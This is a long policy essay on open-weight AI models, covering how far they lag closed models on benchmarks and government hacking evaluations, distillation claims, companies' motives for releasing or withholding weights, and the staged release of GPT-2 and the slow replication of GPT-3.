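The companies that publish the best open-weight models have much more money than a university group, and they stay fairly close to the leaders. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report, a survey of published research, puts this lag at less than a year. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates of 6 to 12 months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from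 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives 4 to 8 months, based on other people's data, after the lag narrowed over two years. These ranges rest on a handful of more specific measurements.

For each date from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. To judge significance, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamplings of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

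UK AISI tested how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get similar tools without safeguards. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such results, and it could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders.

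America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a pupil with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI finds the values of model ability (θ) and task difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, which places every model on one scale. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, and found its ability close to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GPT-5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, had about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task.

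The table lists these results alongside several others. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to find when a closed model had first reached the same score.

| Who measured it | Open-weight model | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | ECI, many benchmarks | 3 months on average |
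| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | ECI, many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI's set of tests | About 6 months |
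| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. UK AISI's tests show the lag on hacking narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch's general average lag grew slightly over a similar period, and its longer October figure for hacking comes from a different set of benchmarks. The security group Lyptus Research had put the lag on hacking tasks at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. These findings are all compatible with a lag of around half a year that hasn't changed much.

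Open-weight models are also cheap to use. UK AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. Some of that difference may be profit margin, but a customer or an attacker still saves the money.

### Why benchmark scores can flatter open-weight models

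Most of the tests with the shortest lags in the table are public. A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data by accident, as happened with Leahy's copy of GPT-2, and a developer can also deliberately train on similar problems. The score then rises more than the model's ability to do new work. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores.

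DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest case. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier, but CAISI found a gap of eight months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, where V4 scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. The difference appeared on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 63. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them because V4 did badly on them.

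Popularity can also mislead. In July 2026, Kimi K3 finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking run by Arena, a site where people vote on answers, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of a comfortable American advantage. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how K3 did in tests by the British and American governments. The testers gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Both the Arena ranking and the government results may be right, since writing answers that people like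 and breaking into a browser are different skills.

Two other problems make the lag look shorter than it is. Closed developers sometimes keep their best model private, so outside testers cannot include it. The figures also measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched, so they are a poor guide to how long today's leader will stay ahead. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking. UK AISI cautioned that its own result, which came from matching models released before that jump, did not predict whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump.

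There are also errors in the other direction. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that CAISI and Epoch both test models in a simple standard set-up, without the coding software that developers train them to use, and that CAISI's choice of a few particular benchmarks hugely affects its overall score. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best from open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In the test of K3, the closed models ran with their safeguards switched off. That is the right way to compare ability, but ordinary customers could not have got the same help from them.

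The private tests seem the better guide to what a model can do with an unfamiliar problem, so the lag for general ability is probably closer to six or eight months than to three. It may be longer for some skills.

### Learning from the leader

Even eight months is surprisingly short given how much less computing the open-weight developers use. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with less than a tenth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-5 the previous August. The two models' ECI scores were 148 and 150, a difference well within the margin of error. A tenfold reduction in half a year is equivalent to a hundredfold reduction a year, faster than even Scher's estimate. The computing estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and K2.5's score may be partly due to practice on public tests. Moonshot may also have had help from its competitors' models.

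In distillation, a developer writes a large number of questions, sends them to a strong model, usually called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers word by word, just as it would train on any other text. The developer doesn't need access to the teacher's weights. It gets thousands of worked solutions in the areas it cares about without having to find good ones by trial and error. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

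In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It said the three had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaching its terms and its ban on customers in China. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its launch.

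Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies using internet addresses, patterns in the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. The claim is specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not publish the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in being believed, since it competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on selling chips to China.

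Even if every number is correct, the count of exchanges does not measure how much the student models improved. DeepSeek accounted for under 1 per cent of the exchanges, so it is hard to credit Claude with much of what DeepSeek's models can do. Moonshot and MiniMax had far more material. To determine the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without Claude's answers, and only the companies could do that.

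Kimi K3's uneven skills are weak evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind on hacking when it did well elsewhere. This would make sense if the teacher models refused to write attacks, because K3 would have had no such answers to learn from. But its developers may equally have had less computing power or less interest in hacking, and the test results don't show which explanation is right.

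If Anthropic's claims are true, they weaken the inevitability argument in one respect. Leahy's second premise, about other groups building such models, suggests that each could do so independently, but a developer that learns from Claude might not have reached the same point as soon without it. How fast capabilities spread would then depend partly on what closed developers let their customers do. A company could slow its imitators by closing suspicious accounts, hiding its model's reasoning or offering its newest model to fewer people, though all of these measures also inconvenience paying customers.

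The claims don't support the idea that keeping weights private is enough to contain a capability. Anthropic had never published Claude's weights, and the alleged copying required only the ordinary paid service. A developer that wanted to prevent such copying entirely would have to stop selling access to its best model. Copying also doesn't make a capability public by itself, since Moonshot still had to decide to release Kimi K3's weights after paying to train it.

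## Why companies give weights away, and when they stop

In July 2026 Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 on its own platform for about a week and a half, then let anyone download the weights. That allowed other firms to offer the same model to Moonshot's customers without having paid to train it. Falling costs help explain how Moonshot could afford to build K3, but not why it gave the weights away. Leahy's prediction depends on companies continuing to release their weights.

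### What a company gains by publishing

A company that publishes weights usually gives up some profit. According to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, any cloud company can host a published model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. If a closed model would earn m dollars of profit per million tokens (the words or parts of words by which providers bill), and customers would buy Q million tokens, the developer risks losing up to m × Q dollars by publishing it. A release therefore makes business sense only if it brings in more than that some other way. A developer with few paying customers has a small Q and risks little.

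Meta earns its money from advertising, so it uses models mainly to power features in its own apps. In a 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta must always have the best technology and must not be locked into a competitor's. The technology writer M.G. Siegler called this the main point of the letter. If outsiders improve a model that Meta gives away, Meta can use the better version in its apps. A free model also limits what OpenAI and Google can charge for theirs, which hurts them more than it hurts an advertising company like Meta.

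Nvidia sells chips, and companies that download a model need chips to run it. In 2019 Nvidia published the training code for Megatron-LM but kept the weights. The code encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's chips, but the weights would have let some of them skip training. Now that so many customers buy chips to run models, publishing weights suits Nvidia better. In October 2026 it released open models that companies can run on their own servers, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Open weights don't always help Nvidia, though. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value because investors wondered whether AI companies would still need to spend so much.

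Moonshot has no advertising or chip business to support it, and has tried instead to charge the companies that host its models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and few customers can afford the machines to run it, as Outlook Business noted, so most will pay somebody to host it. Willison (2026) compared K3's licence with the one for Kimi K2 a year earlier, whose only added condition was that very large commercial users display the model's name. K3's licence also requires a hosting business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The blog Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

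Moonshot then asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report summarised in Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*. The talks were at an early stage and could still have failed. If a host charged Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot would receive up to $4.50, slightly more than Z.ai's full price for GLM-5.2. Anyone can download K3, but a large host that owed Moonshot that much could not compete freely on price, so K3 would not be fully a commodity.

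Publishing weights can also win a little-known company users and investors. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (roughly, its annualized income from current subscriptions and contracts) passed $100 million about a month after it released Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). In May the company raised $2 billion. But K2.5 was a better model than its predecessor, and nobody knows how much Moonshot would have earned if it had kept the weights private.

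Once people have built software around a model, they have a reason to choose the next one from the same family. Alibaba's Qwen has 151,448 derivative models on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as Meta's models have in total, according to the Manhattan Institute. Permissive licences probably help. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of the Chinese models carry one of two standard licences that allow almost any use, compared with 29 per cent of the American ones.

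Recruiting is a weaker reason to release weights. Researchers like others to see and use their work, so a company that releases its weights may find it easier to hire them. But a technical paper provides much of the same prestige, and Meta spent heavily on a new team of researchers whose first model was closed.

National strategy can also push companies towards openness. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese leader Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into this, because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thought China wanted both openness and control but had not decided how to balance them. In the United States, Zuckerberg argued that America and its allies should lead in open models (quoted in Constellation Research, *Meta releases open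 weight Muse Glimmer model*). He wanted lighter rules on training data and did not think restricting foreign models would work.

### Meta changes course twice

Meta shows how quickly these motives can shift. It published Llama 2 for anyone to download in July 2023, and by 2024 it claimed nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its expensively rebuilt AI division, and did not release the weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot, and Meta's shares rose 6 per cent that day. Investors may simply have been relieved that Meta had a competitive model after Llama's middling reception.

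Zuckerberg had promised that some later Muse models would be open, and in August Meta published Muse Glimmer. It has 30 billion weights and can run on a PC with a single consumer graphics card, according to Campus Technology's *Meta Releases Muse Glimmer, an Open-Weight AI Model* (2026). Meta could give away a model that small without undercutting its larger one. OpenAI had done something similar in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss and launched the stronger, closed GPT-5.

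On 15 October, though, Meta also published a version of the larger model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights and describes a licence with "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing. The technology had not changed enough between April and October to explain either decision. Chinese companies had become the main suppliers of open weights, and Meta wanted to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. These were new reasons to publish, and Meta could find new reasons to stop just as quickly.

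### What open weights do to prices and market share

In July 2026 Fortune (2026) compared prices per million output tokens. Anthropic's closed Fable cost $50, K3 cost $15, GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87. These models are not equally good, so the comparison exaggerates the saving. In two papers that tried to compare models of equal ability, open-weight models still cost 70 to 90 per cent less. One of these papers also found that the shares of open and closed models in a marketplace moved with their relative prices and abilities, which suggests that customers treat them as substitutes, at least for some work.

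Prices were still falling in October 2026. DeepSeek and MiniMax released cheaper versions in the week that Nvidia and the start-up Reflection published their models, and MiniMax claimed a 70 per cent cost reduction.

Chinese models have gained most from this. They made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 per cent for American models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from 1.2 per cent of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026 all models from Chinese companies, not only open-weight ones, accounted for more than 45 per cent of weekly tokens. The Manhattan Institute goes too far in citing these numbers as evidence of Chinese dominance. Downloads don't measure regular use, and developers who use OpenRouter can switch models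 easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank or a hospital.

### What investors seem to expect

If openness changes who profits from AI, or how fast it spreads, financial markets might react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, tested this with 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open and 24 closed. He followed the yields on American government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. (A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets by buying it at the current price. In theory, long-term yields rise when people expect rapid growth, or expect a catastrophe that would make saving pointless.)

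Many of the releases were so close together that their 31-day windows overlapped. He therefore estimated all the effects at once, with an equation of this form:

Δyₜ = μ + Σαₛ + Σβₛ + εₜ

Here Δyₜ is the change in the yield on day t, and μ is the average daily trend. Each open release s days from day t adds αₛ, and each closed release adds βₛ. εₜ covers everything else. Adding up the α values from 15 days before a release to 15 days after gives the total movement around a typical open release, and adding up the β values gives the total for a closed one.

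Yields on 30-year bonds rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points around open releases and fell by 0.13 to 0.18 points around closed ones. The difference would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.01), but the rise around open releases was less certain on its own (p between 0.04 and 0.08). Across all releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out. Björkegren also divided the releases by how well the models performed, how far they trailed the best model and, for the open ones, whether they were Chinese. None of these explained the pattern as well as openness did.

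The pattern is much harder to explain. Open models may lead many ordinary firms to borrow for their own servers and software, which would push yields up. Investors may instead expect open releases to bring faster growth, or more danger. The method also assumes that the timing of releases is unrelated to other economic news, and 47 releases is a small sample.

Share prices are more direct evidence of whether open weights reduce closed developers' profits, but the results were weak. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. With the later releases included, Google and Amazon shares did slightly better around open releases. The study also left out Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the companies that matter most now.

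### Why they stop

The m × Q that a company gives up by releasing its weights grows as its model improves, because more people will pay for the model and they will pay more. A company that trails the leaders gives up little by publishing and gains attention, but it has more to lose if it catches up. Moonshot's tighter licence and Meta's decision in April both fit this pattern. The pattern also helps explain why the best models have stayed closed while companies a few months behind give theirs away.

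Competitors can also distil a published model on their own machines, where its developer cannot cut them off. They can generate as many answers as they like and read the probability the model gave to every possible next word. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to produce some early training data for its own model, and the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build one of its products. The Manhattan Institute thinks fear of distillation is partly why leading American developers don't publish even their older models.

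Safety has become a more pressing reason to withhold weights as models have got better at hacking. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Customers, regulators or the courts may blame the developer for such attacks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of their new models before release. Alibaba went further and launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The Chinese government had just proposed export controls on hacking abilities, so caution is a plausible motive. But Alibaba also runs a large cloud business, and keeping the weights to itself could bring in more customers.

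Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and said the model met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework. Zuckerberg also promised in August that an independent board would have the power to approve such criteria, as Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported. If Meta and the board hold to these criteria, a future model could fail them and stay closed.

### Could the supply dry up?

Several companies changed what they were willing to publish within little more than a year.

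| Company | Weights it published | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | GPT-5 and later flagships |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026; Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | The original Muse Spark, April 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026; Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late November 2026 | Free hosting of K3 by large firms; some of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability |
| Alibaba | Many earlier Qwen models | Its latest flagship Qwen, by November 2026 |

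Whether the spread of open weights is inevitable depends on how many companies would have to stop releasing them, and on whether they would stop for the same reason. Suppose five companies publish models close to the best, and each has a 30 per cent chance of stopping in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop that year is 0.3⁵, or about 1 in 400. If instead four of them are in one country, where only a government order is likely to stop them, and that order also has a 30 per cent chance, the chance that all five stop is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, provided the fifth still decides independently.

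The real situation is closer to the second case. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which answer to one government and have trouble getting the same American chips. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that American officials had tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese firms through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Z.ai had reportedly delayed releases as a result. Closed developers had also made distillation harder, and the article suggested that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. That estimate is uncertain, but these pressures all affect several suppliers at once.

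If Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, some companies elsewhere could take their place. Mistral in France has published weights since 2023, and Meta, Nvidia and Reflection all released open models in the second half of 2026. But some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models, so these suppliers are less independent of China than they look. Within China, AI start-ups are not the only companies that publish weights; the phone maker Xiaomi does too.

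Meta's retreat in April did little to slow the spread, because Chinese companies were already publishing stronger models than Llama. This supports Leahy, at least while another company has the means and a motive to publish. Perhaps a dozen companies could now build a model good enough to replace K3.1 Pro, but far fewer have a business reason to give one away. If the Chinese companies stopped, people could still adapt the models already published, but new abilities would reach the public later, and how much later would depend mostly on Meta and a few others. The inevitability argument is therefore strong for abilities that open-weight models already have, but much weaker for those found only in the best closed models.

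### A forecast from 2022

Ben Cottier, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022. He thought it 70 per cent likely that the three leading developers would, on average, become more closed, and he expected them to stay that way. He thought they would want to keep their lead, protect their intellectual property, avoid the attention of regulators and prevent misuse. He was also 65 per cent confident that Google would publish fewer of its best language models. So far he has been right on both counts. Google and OpenAI have released the weights of some smaller models, but they sell access to their best ones and keep those weights to themselves.

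He also expected other groups to keep publishing in reaction, as EleutherAI, Meta and the makers of BLOOM had done. He gave a 70 per cent chance that at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models for the next five years and want to spread what it had. That has also held up. But he expected most other developers to be more than two years behind the leaders, and open-weight models have lagged by much less.

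He was less accurate about who would publish weights and why. He suggested Meta as a candidate, and imagined a rich developer publishing out of pity for poorer researchers or because it accepted that their complaint was fair. Instead, the main publishers have been Chinese companies looking for customers. That is a steadier motive than generosity, but it lasts only as long as publishing is more profitable than selling access.

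Cottier thought it more likely than not that this supply would shrink substantially after five years, from late 2027. Either the leaders would get too far ahead for anyone to copy, or the companies that kept up would decide their models were too dangerous to publish. There were hints of both in November 2026, in the trouble Chinese developers had getting chips and in Alibaba's decision to keep its flagship closed. But Moonshot and Meta had just published their largest open-weight models yet.

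## How much time withholding a model buys

With Moonshot, Meta and others still publishing weights, a company that withholds a model can mostly hope to delay the spread of the model's abilities. OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 and never published GPT-3's weights. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest hacking tools to selected partners. These cases show roughly how long a delay lasts, but it is much harder to tell whether the delay made anyone safer.

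### When a delay is worth having

Suppose a newly released model makes h extra frauds possible each month until banks, websites and the public have adapted, and that adapting takes A months. The release then leads to h × A frauds. If the developer waits D months and nobody prepares, the frauds start D months later and come to the same total. If people do prepare, and each month of waiting shortens the later period of adapting by a fraction s of a month, the delay prevents

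h × s × D

frauds, as long as s × D is no more than A. With 100 frauds a month, a year to adapt and a nine-month delay, preparing at half speed (s = 0.5) would prevent 450 of the 1,200.

A delay can also help when nobody prepares, because each month of waiting is a month without the harm. Some dangers are also tied to a date. Election propaganda, for example, is mostly useless after the vote. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that, during GPT-2's development, people had urged him not to release it before the American elections of November 2018.

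Withholding a model also keeps people from using it for research and other good purposes in the meantime. The delay ends sooner than the developer planned if someone else publishes a similar model first.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 during 2019, and other groups published similar models in between.

| Date in 2019 | OpenAI's releases | Other groups' releases |
|---|---|---|
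| 14 February | 117 million weights | |
| May | 345 million weights | Grover's training code and smaller versions |
| 20 August | 774 million weights | |
| 22 August | | OpenGPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
| September | | Salesforce's CTRL, 1.6 billion weights; the largest Grover |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion weights | |

When OpenAI released the largest and last version of GPT-2, it reported that researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The medium version (345 million parameters, which OpenAI later recounted as 355 million) scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to publish the largest model. But by the same figures, most of the gain over the medium version had already become public in August, when OpenAI released the 774-million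 version.

A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and produced synthetic propaganda for each. Detection programs were not accurate on this text, but they could give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was generating it.

OpenAI also built its own detector, which recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. OpenAI did not think this was good enough to use alone. To see why, suppose that GPT-2 writes 1 in 100 of the posts on a website, and that the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the human-written ones. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI published the detector anyway, while admitting that this would help people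 evade it, and expected detection to get harder as models grew.

So the nine months produced some useful measurements but no defence that worked by itself. OpenAI had few people working on the problem. It named four outside research groups as partners, and in April a member of its policy team alarmed a colleague by pointing out how little research they had to base a decision on. In the formula, s was probably low.

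OpenAI found discussion of misuse but no actual cases. The delay may have prevented misuse, the model may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019.

### The copy from Brown University

On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release and before it released the full GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University published a model of the same size as the full version. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that if two students with no experience of language modelling could do this, an overwhelming number of other people could too.

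OpenAI had kept its full training code private, but Grover's developers had published theirs in May. The students adapted that code and kept most of its settings. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They removed near-duplicates and very short pages. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests. Shevlane places it between OpenAI's two largest versions.

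The cost of the copy is hard to determine. Gokaslan and colleagues valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000. The students trained ten models with different data and methods, using about $500,000 worth of computing in all, which Google gave them for free. The first model turned out to be the best. One of the students told Shevlane that somebody willing to wait more than a month could have trained such a model for under $10,000. A criminal gang could have afforded either of the smaller sums, though it is less clear that it would have wanted to spend the money this way.

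Shevlane estimates that staged release kept malicious people from downloading something like the full GPT-2 for about 4 to 7 months. OpenAI withheld the original for ten weeks after the Brown release, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, but those weeks can't have delayed many people.

### What staged release did to norms

OpenAI also wanted to show other laboratories that they could release a model cautiously. Shevlane, who interviewed 42 people in AI research between 2019 and 2021, calls the effort a partial success.

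Companies mostly went along with it. Others besides Hugging Face and AI21 also held models back. In June 2019 researchers at Facebook and Harvard kept a model of 1.4 billion weights private, although they had trained it for a study of how to detect machine-written text. In early 2020 Google withheld the weights of a chatbot. The senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft had kept Turing-NLG private because of the risks of generated text, and that Nvidia had done the same with Megatron-LM to avoid bad publicity. His account is second-hand, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers behind several of these models. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep their models private.

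A company can impose such a norm because its managers review papers before publication and can stop them. It also employs lawyers, press officers and policy staff to consider what might go wrong. A university has little of this. Many academics also resented OpenAI for briefing journalists before most scientists could try the model. They thought it was their job to find out what a model can do, and they couldn't do that without access to it.

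OpenAI's secrecy prompted some of the copying it was trying to slow down, because some researchers who could not get the access they needed built their own models. OpenAI offered Zellers's group only a demonstration of a version smaller than the largest, without the controls the group needed for its research, so the group trained Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it.

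Even those who broke the norm tried to look responsible. Zellers at first gave the largest version of Grover only to researchers who emailed him, and he checked them by searching for their names on Google. Before publishing CTRL, Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, and wrote that this process drew on values from across society. Shevlane found that the Partnership's own staff had supplied a list of questions and had not recommended release, and that Salesforce kept its answers confidential. The consultation was hardly a public debate, but a year earlier a company would not have felt any need for it.

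### Jack Clark looks back

Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, reconsidered the episode five years later, while working at Anthropic. He wrote in *Import AI 375* that people had since done everything OpenAI had warned about, but mostly much later, with far better models, and with less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade writing to make money online, was one OpenAI had not listed.

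He thought OpenAI was wrong to imagine an attacker as skilled as itself. Few such attackers exist, and misuse spread only when somebody made the technology very easy to use, as ChatGPT did for text. His other example, the image generator Stable Diffusion, is more awkward for supporters of open weights, because its public weights let people build simple tools around it.

Clark's account is the closest thing to a test of the GPT-2 delay. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, but the harms OpenAI feared remained rare until much better models existed. So there was probably little harm for the delay to prevent (a small h in the formula), however well people used the time.

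Clark also suspected that OpenAI had provoked people into copying GPT-2 to prove it wrong, and that fewer would have done so if it had published the model. The interviews with Zellers, the Brown students and Leahy partly support this. But nobody would have needed to copy GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it in February, so the number of copies is a poor measure of whether the delay failed.

Last, he argued that nobody can control a technology that gets more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. A public estimate put the cost of training GPT-2 at $50,000 in 2019, and he estimated that it would be $250 in 2024. He doubled both figures to be conservative, which still leaves a fall from $100,000 to $500. His argument seems right for a permanent restriction, but it is a weaker objection to a short one. A 200-fold fall in five years is about 2.9-fold a year, so the cost falls by little more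 than half in nine months.

### GPT-3 took two years

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and announced its API in June. EleutherAI had cited a lead of about six months, and the senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the lead was a year at best, but public copies took longer than either estimate to appear.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Published | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
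| GPT-J | EleutherAI | 6 billion | June 2021 | 13 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | February 2022 | 21 |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | 24 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | 26 |

Because Meta offered OPT-175B only to researchers, a member of the public who wanted weights on GPT-3's scale waited more than two years.

The six-month estimate looks more accurate if it refers to how soon another rich organisation could build such a model for itself. Huawei described PanGu-α, which Shevlane lists among the GPT-3-like models that stayed private, in April 2021, eleven months after the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI was right that well-funded organisations would build such models, but they took nearly twice as long as the estimate, and the public waited about four times as long to get one.

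EleutherAI had expected to move faster. Leahy said that a full copy of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, could be ready as early as August 2021, according to The Batch's *Language Models Want to Be Free*. The group never finished one. Leahy told Shevlane that GPT-2 would generally fit on a single chip, but that GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which he thought would take five to ten good engineers. Google could not lend enough hardware, and the group was ready to give up in December 2020 when CoreWeave offered to help. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed CoreWeave's orders. In a discussion reported by InfoQ (2022), Leahy said the group had enough computing power for only one full training run of GPT-NeoX-20B. The group found that model excellent at science and mathematics but thought it could do better on ordinary language tasks.

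OpenAI withheld the weights of both GPT-2 and GPT-3, which gained it about six months with GPT-2 and two years with GPT-3. The gap was longer for GPT-3 mainly because it cost more to replicate. Withholding GPT-3 would have gained less time if more chips had been for sale in 2021, or if Meta had decided sooner to publish its own model.

During those two years, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API and approved the applications people built. It could learn more this way than from delaying GPT-2, because it could watch real customers and change its rules in response. Cohere and AI21 later adopted similar conditions. Shevlane noticed that AI21's terms of use linked the company's own name to OpenAI's charter, apparently by mistake. He gives no figure for how much misuse these controls stopped, which would be hard to measure because nobody offered the same model without them.

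### What speeds up a copy

Ben Cottier, whose forecasts about publication have mostly held up, also tried to estimate how much each of OpenAI's decisions about GPT-3 had mattered. He examined nine large language models, using their papers, code records and logs, and consulted people who had trained such models. For each question he gave a best guess and a range he thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true answer.

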